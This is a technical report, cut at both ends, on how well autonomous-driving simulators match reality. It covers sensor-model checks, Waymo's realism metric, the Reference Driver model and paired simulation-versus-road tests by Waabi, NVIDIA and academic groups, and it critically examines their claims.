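It is less relevant for a developer using the simulator for testing. Gigapixel's plain boxes were useful for training, but they are unsuitable for testing whether a camera can pick out a pedestrian at dusk. Agreement between a real frame and its simulated copy is better, though limited, evidence of whether a simulated test can replace a real one.

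### Radar and lidar

Radar and lidar measure physical quantities, so engineers can check a simulated sensor against a real one. They put an object of known size in a known place, measure it with the real sensor, rebuild the scene in the simulator and compare the readings.

The chip maker NVIDIA has published an account of how it checked the simulated radar in its DRIVE Sim simulator against real radar. It decided against testing the simulated data by running driving software on it, because it said this would only check whether the data is good enough to trigger the right function. A simulated radar could place a lorry two metres from its true position and still make the car brake. Comparing simulated and real readings directly is a stricter test of the sensor model, but it does not show which of the remaining errors would affect the driving.

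The simulator sends out rays in the pattern of the radar's beam. When a ray hits an object, the simulator creates more rays based on how the object's material reflects or transmits radio waves. It then imitates the radar's processing, which separates genuine returns from background noise. Sensor makers usually keep that processing secret, so NVIDIA had to estimate it.

For the real measurements, NVIDIA drove a test vehicle to an open site in California with few unwanted reflections. The targets were two metal corner reflectors, which send radar waves straight back to their source. One had a radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar, of about 37 square metres, and the other had one of about 3. A lidar on the vehicle's roof supplied the reference positions.

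In the first experiment, engineers recorded a reflector at 1,211 positions across half of the radar's field of view and assumed that the other half would behave the same. The simulated radar covered a similar area, with differences beyond 80 metres. NVIDIA reports that errors in distance, angle and reflected strength had averages and spreads of the same order of magnitude in simulation and reality. This is a loose standard, because one value can be several times the other and still meet it. NVIDIA attributes the discrepancies mainly to uncertainty about the exact reflector positions.

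The second experiment is more revealing. A radar may merge two objects that stand close together, such as a pedestrian beside a parked car. NVIDIA placed two reflectors at various separations and counted how many objects each radar reported. It called a result a success if the real and simulated percentages differed by less than 20 points. Of the 15 comparisons, 11 meet that standard, one misses it by a hair with a difference of exactly 20 points, and three are far outside it:

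| Position of the reflectors | What the radar reported | Real radar | Simulated radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m away at 45° to one side, 1 m apart | Two objects | 5% of scans | 100% of scans |
| 50 m straight ahead, 0.5 m apart | One object | 100% of scans | 5% of scans |
| 100 m straight ahead, both at the same point | One object | 100% of scans | 60% of scans |

In the first two rows, the simulated radar separates objects that the real one merges. This is the more dangerous error, because the simulated car would detect a pedestrian whom the real radar would merge with a car beside her. In the third row, the simulated radar reports a second object that isn't there. NVIDIA attributes the mismatches to its estimate of the radar's secret processing and to a specification that gave the radar's separating power at only a few angles. It concludes that the simulated separation is close enough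 to the real radar's. That conclusion seems too generous for a developer who needs to test with pedestrians among parked cars.

In the third experiment, the vehicle drove towards the reflectors at 10, 40 and 80 kilometres an hour. Radar measures speed from the change in frequency of the returning wave, and above a certain speed the measurement wraps round, like an odometer passing its highest number. At 80 kilometres an hour, both the real and the simulated radar showed peaks at about −20 and +10 metres a second, so the simulator reproduced this wrapping. The agreement was weaker at higher speeds, where small errors in the vehicle's estimated position have more effect.

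All of these tests used metal reflectors in an empty field. NVIDIA describes the work as a first iteration and lists vehicles, pedestrians and motorbikes as the next targets. Their shapes and mixed materials make the reflections far more complicated, and a city street adds reflections from walls and guard rails.

NVIDIA names two ways to check synthetic lidar data. One compares the synthetic readings with the sensor's specifications and with real experiments. The other compares networks trained on real data with networks trained on synthetic data. A useful measure to compare is the number of laser pulses that return from a pedestrian. If a lidar sends out pulses 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, about 28 of them hit a person 50 metres away, but only about 7 hit a person at 100 metres. Dark clothing might absorb enough light that half of those 7 never return. A simulator that returns all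 of them would then give the perception network twice as many returns as it would get on the road, and this error matters most at long range, where there are few returns to begin with.

### Scoring simulated road users

Even with perfect sensor data, a simulation is a poor test if its drivers behave unrealistically. Montali and colleagues point out that cars replaying a recording seem much more aggressive than real ones, while cars that follow a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model are too accommodating. Waymo set up its Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 to measure how well simulators reproduce the behavior of real drivers.

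Like open-loop scoring, measuring how far simulated drivers depart from a recording would penalize other choices that are just as realistic. Counting collisions doesn't work either, because simulated cars that never move never collide, as Montali and colleagues note.

The challenge instead scores a simulator on the probability it assigns to what really happened. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the official page for the challenge, entrants receive a map and one second of recorded movement, and their simulators produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. The simulators represent these road users as moving boxes and generate no images. They must also model the self-driving car separately from the other road users, so that a new release of the driving software could in principle replace that model.

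Suppose a car is approaching a light that has just turned amber. Simulator A stops the car in all 32 versions, while simulator B stops it in 24 and drives on in 8. In the recording, the driver drove on. Simulator B scores better because it gave that outcome a probability of 8/32, or 25%, while simulator A gave it almost none. If the driver had stopped, A would have scored better, with 100% against 75%. The logarithmic loss described earlier averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Over many amber lights, the best score goes to the simulator whose cars drive on as often as real drivers do.

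The challenge does this for ten features at each step. Four describe an object's motion by its speed, its acceleration and the corresponding quantities for turning. Three describe how close it comes to other road users, and the last three cover the road edge and red lights. A weighted average of the ten gives a realism score between 0 and 1. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists weights of 0.25 for collisions and 0.10 for time to collision in the 2025 version.

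SMART-R1 is a simulator trained first on recordings and then by reinforcement learning. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), it scores 0.7855 on the 2025 metric, the highest in the comparison. A simulator that keeps every road user at a constant velocity scores 0.3985. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit entries to the leaderboards.

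Scores from different years can't be compared directly, because Waymo keeps changing the metric. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version. That is respectable for a simulator whose rules didn't come from Waymo's recordings, but it also shows that a simulator can score fairly high without capturing much that is particular to human drivers.

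A higher realism score doesn't necessarily mean better driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports a score of 0.68 for a policy trained by self-play alone and 0.725 after adding a little human driving data. A model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks than the self-play policies. Such mistakes may be acceptable in a simulated road user, since real drivers also make them, but only if the simulated collisions resemble real ones.

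The official score may not reliably measure how well simulated traffic matches real driving. Some of the recorded collisions probably never happened and come from errors in the vehicles' estimated positions. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an analysis of hypothetical road users who behave exactly like the recorded humans but never collide or leave the road. They score 0.72, compared with 0.82 for road users who also reproduce the recorded collision rate. A simulator can therefore score higher by copying errors in the data. The score also covers only some of the road users in each scene, mainly those with long enough recordings, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds collision and violation rates for all moving road users.

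### Why ordinary traffic says little about near-crashes

A simulator could reproduce ordinary traffic almost perfectly and still misrepresent how people behave just before a crash, because the recordings it learns from contain almost no real crashes. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 89 metres in eight seconds. At the American rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, 50,000 recordings of that length would contain an average of 0.005 crashes involving the recorded car. Even if minor bumps were a hundred times as common, the whole set would probably contain none or one. Most apparent crashes in such data are therefore errors, as they were in the human drives in Waymax.

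Near-crashes are more common than crashes but still too rare to have much effect on an average over ordinary driving. Lu, Zhu and Wang had a similar problem with a simulator they built to let engineers adjust how cautious or fast each driver is. Their theory predicts that speed will be easy to control, because every moment of driving provides evidence about it, and that collisions will be hard to control because they are so rare. They improved control over safety by replacing a fixed threshold for risky driving with a gradual scale, so that drivers who came fairly close to a hazard also counted. They warn that the measured improvement must be considered alongside checks that the movements remain physically plausible.

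In 2023, Yan and colleagues made an early attempt to match crash statistics directly, using a traffic model called NeuralNDE. One part of the model learns ordinary driving from recordings, including some from a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Another part checks whether the vehicles' next movements would lead to a collision. It corrects most of those that would, but lets a few through, at a rate chosen so that simulated crashes happen about as often as real ones. They also compared the types and severity of the simulated crashes with real statistics, along with vehicle speeds and the distances between vehicles.

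Since the developers set the simulated crash rate themselves, a match with the real rate is weak evidence of realism. A match in the types and severity of crashes is better evidence, to the extent that nobody tuned the model to reproduce them. But even if all these statistics match across many crashes, they don't establish how a particular driver would respond if the tested car cut in front of them, or whether they would brake in time.

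### The Reference Driver

In 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published the Reference Driver (ReD), a model of how human drivers respond to a possible collision, in *Nature Communications*. A developer could use it to control other drivers in a simulation. Waymo uses it mainly as a benchmark, to compare how its own system avoids collisions with how a "careful and competent" human driver would (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, estimates when an attentive driver would start to react, while the Reference Driver also models what the driver does next.

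The theory behind it is active inference, which treats behaviour as an attempt to minimise surprise over time. A driver expects to stay in lane, keep moving and not hit anything. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, turn this into a program that repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. It estimates where the other car is from how large the car would look to a driver and how fast that size is changing. If the change is too small for a person to notice, the program doesn't register it.
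2. It generates many possible paths for the other car. At first it favours paths that obey the rules, such as staying in lane, but it relaxes that assumption once the other driver breaks them.
3. It calculates how badly the current plan would turn out on those paths. This is the surprise, which builds up over time.
4. When the accumulated surprise reaches a threshold, it tries out a limited number of new plans. It chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy, a combined score for things like risk of collision, hard braking and leaving the lane.
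5. It carries out the plan with human limitations, including 0.2 seconds to move a foot from one pedal to the other.

In one simulated run, the model drives at 15 metres a second, 1.5 seconds behind another car. The car in front brakes hard. The change takes 0.6 seconds to become noticeable, the surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and the foot takes 0.2 seconds to reach the brake, so the model starts to slow down after 1.4 seconds. If the situation worsens faster, the surprise builds faster and the model responds sooner.

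Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in the first two conflicts below. They then tested it on the third without changing anything.

| Conflict | Human data | How the model compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes | Combined results of earlier studies of brake response times, and braking recorded on roads in the US and Africa | It responded later when the gap was larger and braked harder in more urgent cases, as people do |
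| An oncoming car crosses into the lane | 21 or 22 responses in each of three variants, from a driving simulator in Leeds | It usually escaped or crashed in the same variants as people, but with different steering times |
| A car turns right into the driver's path | 26 responses in each of two variants, from a driving simulator in Guelph, Canada | Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones |

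The third result is the most impressive, because the model had no chance to adapt to it. In the second, the model reproduced a human failure. Most people steered behind the oncoming car, towards the opposite lane, when it crossed at a sharp angle, and towards the shoulder when it only partly entered their lane. At the angle in between, they couldn't tell where the car was going, and most crashed. The model crashed in 82.3% of its runs at that angle.

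Schumann and colleagues tested ADAPT, a leading data-driven model trained on large collections of recorded driving, on the oncoming car. It did much worse than the other models and did not capture human behaviour well. They suggest that critical situations were too rare in its training data. They tested only one data-driven model, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic about recorded traffic.

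The Reference Driver clearly fails to match human drivers in some ways. When the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its reactions also vary less than those of real drivers, because it represents one driver with fixed settings. About a tenth of the people in the faster variant of the junction test crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted. The model leaves out distraction, which makes sense for a benchmark of careful driving but would be a mistake for simulating the traffic around a robotaxi.

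It is less clear that the model represents a careful and competent driver. Schumann and colleagues fitted it to what ordinary participants did, and some of its human limitations make it crash more. When they let it consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate with the oncoming car fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. When they removed the gradual build-up of surprise, it avoided every crash in the faster junction variant. But it then crashed in most runs where the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, because it braked to a halt and could no longer steer away. The benchmark's difficulty therefore depends partly on settings chosen by hand. A driving system could beat the Reference Driver at its usual setting but lose to the version that considers more plans.

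Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo, so the company helped write the standard it measures itself against. Outsiders can at least examine it, because Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use. The announcement includes no results for Waymo's own system.

The tests also cover a narrow range of conflicts. Each has one other vehicle, which follows a set course whatever the modelled driver does. The model doesn't account for fog, darkness or glare, and it lacks the perceptual limits needed to simulate a driver's response to a pedestrian who walks into the road from the side. Schumann and colleagues add that they have tested it only in an Anglo-American setting, where some traffic rules, such as those on turning right at a red light, differ from those in Europe. Waymo hopes to apply the model to thousands of scenarios automatically, but there is no evidence yet that it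 would match human drivers across so many.

### From realistic inputs to the same behaviour

Suppose a simulator passes all these checks. Neither people nor the detector can tell its images from real ones, its radar readings are accurate to within 3%, and its drivers behave like people. A robotaxi is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car travelling at 30 miles an hour, and its planner turns only if it has at least 5 seconds. On the real road the oncoming car is 68 metres away, which gives 5.1 seconds, so the robotaxi turns. In the simulator the sensors place the car at 66 metres, which gives 4.9 seconds, so the robotaxi waits. The simulated test ends without a collision and is recorded as a pass, but it never tested the turn that the robotaxi makes on the real road.

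Simulated sensors that are accurate separately can also fail to match each other. If the simulated camera shows a pedestrian a tenth of a second before the simulated radar does, software that combines the two may briefly treat her as two objects or discard her as noise. Checking each sensor separately would miss this. A much larger error, such as a van of the wrong colour, may not affect the driving.

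The size of an input error therefore does not reliably predict its effect. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself establish that the driving system behaves the same way. A developer needs paired tests of the driving itself to find that out.

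## Does a system drive the same way in simulation and on the road?

The most direct way to find out is a paired test, in which the same software drives the same scenario in reality and in simulation. Developers and researchers have run such tests on highways, a test track, a residential street and the floor of a robotics lab.

### How a paired test works

One of the clearest public descriptions comes from the founder of Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes roughly the following steps, applied here to the pedestrian who steps out from behind a delivery van:

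1. A real car drives down the street and records its sensor readings, its software's decisions and its path.
2. Engineers use the recording to build a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the scene with the same van, pedestrian, light and road surface.
3. The simulator plays the first moments of the scene, so that the software starts from the same situation as it did in the real car.
4. The software then takes over. It receives simulated sensor readings and sends back steering and braking commands, the simulator moves the car, and the other road users react. This continues for up to a few tens of seconds.
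5. Engineers lay the simulated path over the real one and measure how far apart the two cars are at each moment.

The simulated and real drives have to use the same software release, or engineers can't tell whether the simulator or an update caused a difference between them. The tests are short because the two drives diverge over time. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi uses snippets of about 20 seconds. A test of that length would miss an error that builds up over several minutes, such as a slow drift in the truck's estimated position.

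Engineers also need to know how much real drives of the same scene differ. Suppose a car repeats the pedestrian scene five times on a test track and stops between 2.0 and 2.6 metres short of a dummy. A simulated stop at 2.4 metres matches as well as another real drive would, while one at 1.5 metres suggests an error in the simulator. On a public road the scene happens only once, so the developer has no such range to compare the simulation with.

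### Why matching averages is weaker

Instead of comparing simulated and real driving situation by situation, a developer could compare totals, such as how often the vehicle brakes hard per thousand miles. Urtasun objects that two systems can have similar totals but react very differently to each situation. In her example, both vehicles brake hard, the simulated one because it wrongly detects pedestrians in crowded scenes and the real one because it wrongly detects shredded tyre on the highway.

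Suppose a truck brakes hard 20 times in 10,000 miles both in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons. If the simulated braking is caused by a fault in the pedestrian detector, fixing the detector will bring the simulated total to zero, but the real truck will still brake hard 20 times over the same distance.

Comparing totals is still a useful first check, because a large mismatch shows that something is wrong with the simulator or the mix of scenes.

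### Waabi's 99.7% realism score

In March 2025, Waabi announced that its simulator, Waabi World, had achieved a realism score of 99.7% in paired tests. Urtasun gives this formula:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The distance is the gap between the simulated truck and the real one. "Relative" implies that Waabi divides this gap by something, but the post doesn't define the denominator. The most natural guess is the distance travelled. A score of 99.7% would then allow an average gap of 0.3% of that distance, or 0.9 metres over 300 metres of road. A 2.6-metre-wide truck centred in a 3.7-metre lane has about 0.55 metres to spare on each side, so a sideways gap of 0.9 metres could put it over the line.

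The figure Urtasun gave TTNews fits this guess. She said that when a truck advances 30 metres, Waabi can predict where everything will be within 10 centimetres, which is 0.33% of the distance. This is not necessarily more precise than 0.9 metres, because the gap could grow with distance. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 1 metre after 300 metres, and 2 metres by the end of a 20-second test at 30 metres a second.

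The gap may well not grow like this. Software that steers towards the middle of its lane will also correct sideways errors in simulation, so most of the gap is probably along the road. A simulated truck that is 0.9 metres ahead of the real one at highway speed is 0.03 seconds early, which would rarely matter. But the score counts sideways gaps and gaps along the road equally, so a reader can't tell a harmless gap from a dangerous one.

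A simulator could even miss a manoeuvre and still score highly. Suppose the denominator is the full length of a 600-metre test, and the real truck changes lane while the simulated one stays in its lane. If their speeds match, the trucks are never more than about 3.7 metres apart, or 0.6% of 600 metres, so the test would score at least 99.4%. Waabi published five example scores ranging from 99.0% to 99.8%, and three of them are below 99.4%. Waabi says both trucks performed the same manoeuvre in those examples, but this can't be determined from the scores alone.

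An average over many tests can hide large gaps between simulation and the road in a few of them. If 990 tests out of 1,000 have a gap of 0.1% and the other ten have a gap of 20%, the average is about 0.3%. Those ten might be the tests in which the real truck braked hard and the simulated one kept driving.

Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving. That claim is far too strong, because the score's denominator is undefined. Her post doesn't give the number of tests, though TTNews reports that Waabi runs many thousands of snippets. Neither mentions an independent check. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, told TTNews that a 99.7% match is a strong result, but that its significance is unclear without technical details. Wayve also develops driverless cars, but his judgement seems fair. Waabi is right to compare how the vehicle drives rather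 than how the images look. To make the result useful to outsiders, it would need to publish the sideways and lengthwise gaps separately, the worst cases, and how often the simulated and real drives ended the same way.

Comparing different aspects of simulated and real driving separately can reveal faults that a single score would hide. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this for J-turns, in which a reversing car spins to face the way it is travelling. The researchers used simulation to find the conditions in which a real attempt would be least risky, then ran the real trials in those conditions at about 6 metres a second. They compared the shape of the simulated and real turns separately from their rate. The simulated and real vehicles performed the same rotation, but the comparison revealed a defect that neither set of data showed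 on its own.

### From simulated failures to a test track

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few near-collisions, so most paired tests made from them are easy. Developers can create dangerous pairs by starting with simulated scenes and recreating them with a real car on a test track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020).

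The researchers first built a digital twin of part of the site from lidar, camera and location data. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction and a pedestrian crosses in front of it, hesitates partway and then continues. The runs varied in how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. A program tried different combinations in simulation and measured how close each run came to breaking a safety rule. The researchers then chose representative safe and unsafe cases and repeated them with the real car and a pedestrian dummy.

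Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the rest were false alarms. In at least one run of these unsafe cases, the real car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and none led to a collision.

The second error has a much lower rate, but it can affect more cases because a simulator normally produces far more passes than failures. If a developer simulates 1,000 scenes and 990 pass, then at the rates Fremont and colleagues found, about six of the ten failures would be real, and about 66 of the passes would actually be unsafe. This exaggerates the problem for ordinary driving, because all their cases came from one deliberately awkward scenario. But it shows why developers should use some of their track time to check passes, even though failures are more interesting to investigate.

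The car and the pedestrian followed similarly shaped paths in simulation and on the track, but details such as the smallest distance between car and pedestrian differed. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed, because the driving software didn't always do exactly the same thing. Those differences were smaller, so they probably don't explain the whole gap between simulation and track. The experiment is six years old and covers one manoeuvre at one site, so we can't infer much about current simulators from its percentages. Its design is still good, because it includes checks of the passes as well as the failures.

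### Four ways to test the same small car

A track test can show that simulation and reality disagree without showing which part of the simulator is responsible. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, three researchers in Munich looked for the cause by making the test real one part at a time. They compared four set-ups:

- Simulation, in which the car, its sensors and its surroundings are all simulated.
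- Vehicle in the loop, in which a real car moves across a real floor, but its software receives only simulated sensor readings.
- Mixed reality, in which the real car uses its real sensors and a program adds simulated obstacles to the readings.
- The real world, with real obstacles.

The car was a small-scale model with a camera and a lidar depth sensor. It drove around a track in a 6-by-6-metre lab and had to avoid two obstacles. In the easy layout, both obstacles stood on straight sections. In the hard layout, the first stood on a bend and the second just after the bend. A second room had a different track and a busier background.

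The researchers tested two driving systems. One was Dave-2, the network that turns camera images into driving commands, which they had trained on 50 real laps of the first track. The other was a modular system that detected obstacles by lidar. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the track:

| Driving system and layout | Real world | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
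|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar system, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

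The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29. The simulation missed all seven real failures, and all five of its own failures were false alarms. Someone comparing only the totals might wrongly conclude that the simulation was slightly optimistic but roughly right.

For the lab, the camera network drove worse in simulation than in reality, but for the second room it drove better. In the lab, it had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked so different that it drove off the track while avoiding an obstacle. In the second room, the unfamiliar real background probably made it drive worse, and the simulator did not reproduce that effect. A developer therefore couldn't correct this simulator's results by assuming that they always erred in the same direction.

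For the lidar system, the researchers isolated the cause. They repeated the hard layout but gave the planner the exact position of each obstacle, so it no longer relied on the lidar. The car then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The real car had failed because it detected obstacles too late, and the simulated lidar was too perfect to reveal this.

The physics of the simulated car were also wrong. When steering left, its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. The error on right turns was only 0.16 metres, so the researchers suspect that the simulator had been calibrated on right turns. Yet once the planner had the exact obstacle positions, the simulated and real paths were close, presumably because the planner kept correcting the car's course and so compensated for much of the steering error. A tester who measured only the steering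 error might have blamed the wrong component for differences between the paths.

Putting a real car in the loop nearly eliminated the errors in steering, but didn't help the camera network, which still received simulated images. The lidar system failed in two of its eight runs with this set-up, which was closer to its four failures in the real world. But it hit a different obstacle and left the track in a different place, so those failures were poor matches for the real ones.

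Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures in every row. In the hard layout, the camera network's path in mixed reality was within 0.30 metres of its real one, compared with 3.25 metres in simulation. These figures are Fréchet distances, the length of the shortest leash that could connect two people throughout a walk if each followed one of the paths without turning back. The match is impressive but not very surprising, since most of each mixed image came from the real camera in the real room.

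The experiment used a toy-sized car, simple tracks and a simulator whose images weren't fully photorealistic. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but the problems could be larger or smaller, and the experiment doesn't show by how much. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that testing on real but scaled-down vehicles does not by itself show that results carry over to full-size ones.

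### A real vehicle among virtual traffic

Mixed reality is also possible with a full-size vehicle. Urtasun (2025), in *The ultimate driving test for AI*, describes how Waabi drives a real truck down a test track while a version of its simulator runs on the truck's computer. The simulator generates other road users and, within a few milliseconds, changes the truck's real camera and lidar readings to include them. The driving software responds, the real brakes and steering carry out its commands, and the virtual road users react to what the truck does.

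Suppose Waabi wants to test how its truck responds to a child who runs out from behind a parked car. The truck drives on an empty track while a simulator feeds it readings of a parked car and a child. If the truck brakes too late, nobody gets hurt, and the simulator can calculate how badly it failed because it has the child's exact position. Engineers can then repeat the test at once, without having to repair a dummy.

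Such a test uses the real tyres, brake delay and road surface, which are hard to simulate. But the child is still simulated, so the results depend on whether a real child would run like that and look like that to the sensors. The program that changes the readings also adds a small error, because it causes a delay that wouldn't occur in normal driving. If the delay is 5 milliseconds, a truck travelling at 30 metres a second moves another 15 centimetres before it receives the readings.

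Virtual objects also have to appear in the right place. In the small-car study, the researchers put a real obstacle and its virtual copy at the same position and measured how much the two overlapped in the image, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For a single obstacle, the overlap was 0.81 at 40 centimetres and 0.68 at 160 centimetres. For two obstacles side by side, it fell from 0.75 to 0.29. On a full-size truck, a similar misalignment could make a virtual pedestrian appear in the next lane.

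Urtasun says that Waabi had used mixed reality as a central testing method for more than two years by July 2025. She also says that the truck responds to virtual road users as if they were physically there, but gives no results to support this. Waabi could test the claim with paired runs, for example by having the truck approach a real foam car and then a virtual copy of it. Foam cars would work for simple cases, but not for the crowds and drunk drivers that make mixed reality attractive.

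### The same result by a different path

A car may pass the same test in simulation and on the road but drive quite differently in each. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example. It presents a tool that turns a recorded drive into a simulated scene. The tool rebuilds the road and parked cars in the CARLA simulator and uses Gaussian splatting to produce camera images that resemble the recording.

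They tested it with a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre residential street in Munich, which has three bends and parked cars narrowing the lane. A version of Dave-2 steered, while a separate controller kept the speed at 20 kilometres an hour. The car drove the street three times in reality, three times in the reconstructed scene, and three times in the same scene with CARLA's ordinary images:

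| | Real street | Cam2Sim images | Ordinary CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% in each run | 100% in each run | 21%, 23% and 20% |
| Time-ordered path compared with the real one (Fréchet distance) | – | 2.22 m | Not reported |
| Share of the path outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | Not reported |

With the reconstructed images, the simulated car always reached the end of the route, as the real car did. With ordinary CARLA images, the simulated car left the road twice and crashed into another car once, all within the first quarter of the route.

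The simulated car spent two thirds of its route outside the corridor that the real car never left. While outside, it was about half a metre past the edge on average. It also steered more smoothly than the real car. These differences didn't change the result on this street, but with a cyclist beside the parked cars or a lorry coming the other way, half a metre might have determined whether the car hit something. The test included no moving traffic because the tool can't yet reconstruct it.

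Three runs are also very few. By the rule used earlier for fatalities, three successes in three runs rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary CARLA images are unsuitable for testing this network on this street, but much weaker evidence that the reconstructed images are good enough. Jannussi and colleagues describe the validation as preliminary.

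### Does OmniDreams rank policies correctly?

Developers who only want to know which of two versions of their software is better don't need a simulated drive to match a real one. The simulator only has to rank the two versions correctly. In June 2026, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reported a test of whether NVIDIA's world model can do this.

The test compared OmniDreams with NuRec, NVIDIA's simulator of reconstructed scenes. Both ran inside AlpaSim, which supplied the same traffic and physics, so only the camera images differed. Four policies drove for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes. NVIDIA had built one of them from OmniDreams itself. The other three were a single driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, using four cameras, two cameras and one. The four policies ranked in the same order in both simulators by their total number of collisions and road departures.

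The agreement between OmniDreams and NuRec is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the four policies are the same model with progressively fewer cameras. The model should drive worse with fewer cameras in almost any reasonable simulator. With those three in the expected order, the fourth policy can take only four places in the ranking, so two simulators would agree on its place a quarter of the time by chance. That policy, which was built from OmniDreams, came first in both simulators, so a bias in OmniDreams towards its own policy doesn't seem to explain the result.

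A harder test would rank policies of similar quality but different design, such as successive releases of the same software. Developers most need help choosing between policies like these.

### Can a reconstruction stand in for the road?

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* concludes from this ranking that the world model is "a faithful proxy of the real world" for evaluating policies. The argument is that OmniDreams ranks the policies as NuRec does, and that NuRec is a good substitute for reality because its scenes were fitted to real recordings. To keep NuRec close to those recordings, the test counts a collision or road departure only if the car is within 4 metres of the original car's path.

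The second step is an assumption, because none of the four policies drove these scenes on a real road. Even when a reconstruction closely matches a recording, a policy can drive differently in it than it would on the street. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish between real data used to build a simulator and real data used to evaluate it, and the NuRec recordings were used to build one. The 4-metre limit is also generous, since it lets the car move a full lane to the side, where reconstructed images are already less reliable.

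The two simulators may also agree because they share errors. Both use the same recorded traffic, which can't react, so if the policy slows down and a recorded car hits it from behind, both will count a collision. In a related test, Alpamayo 1.5 was in a collision in 6.9% of 574 scenes, and rear collisions accounted for 5.3 percentage points of that. Some of those may have been the policy's fault, but any caused by the traffic's inability to react would make the simulators agree without providing evidence about real roads.

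The policies also had to drive differently from how they would in a car. OmniDreams generates images in batches, so each policy could make a new plan only every 533 milliseconds, compared with every 100 milliseconds in the related test. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 6 metres in 533 milliseconds, far enough to matter when a pedestrian has just stepped out.

Even if simulation ranked driving policies perfectly, their real failure rates would remain unknown. If every policy crashed three times as often in simulation as on the road, the order would stay the same. A correct ranking might be enough to choose a release, but a safety case requires an estimate of how often that release will crash on the road.

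### How realism falls away from the recorded path

NVIDIA also tested how realistic the images stay when a policy leaves the recorded path. It took paths that policies had driven in the two simulators, replayed each path in both, and grouped the videos by their average distance from the original drive. It then compared each group with recorded video using the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), where lower scores are better.

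The two simulators were about equally realistic near the recorded path. Farther from it, NuRec's score worsened rapidly, while OmniDreams' score stayed much more stable. This fits the known weakness of reconstructions away from the recorded path.

FVD measures only whether the video resembles real driving footage in general. No camera recorded the street from the new position, so nobody knows what the policy should have seen there. The result is good evidence that OmniDreams' images stay believable away from the recorded path, but it doesn't show that they match the real street.

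It also undermines the argument that NuRec can stand in for reality. NuRec is a reasonable reference only near the recorded path, but OmniDreams would be most useful away from that path.

OmniDreams videos also become less realistic as they go on. In another test, NVIDIA divided 20-second videos into four equal parts and used FVD to measure how much each differed from real footage. With the best training method, the FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. With an earlier method, it rose from 109.3 to 409.2. The policy comparison also used 20-second drives, so a policy that runs into trouble near the end is responding to less realistic images than one that runs into trouble at the start.

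### AlpaSim and real drives

Results from real drives would be better evidence than a comparison between two simulators. NVIDIA claims to have such evidence for AlpaSim, saying its simulated drives are realistic enough to improve real-world validation. The claim comes from *Sim2Val* (2025), a method that combines paired simulated and real results to estimate real-world performance more precisely. NVIDIA says on a promotional page that this reduces the variance of key real-world metrics by up to 83%.

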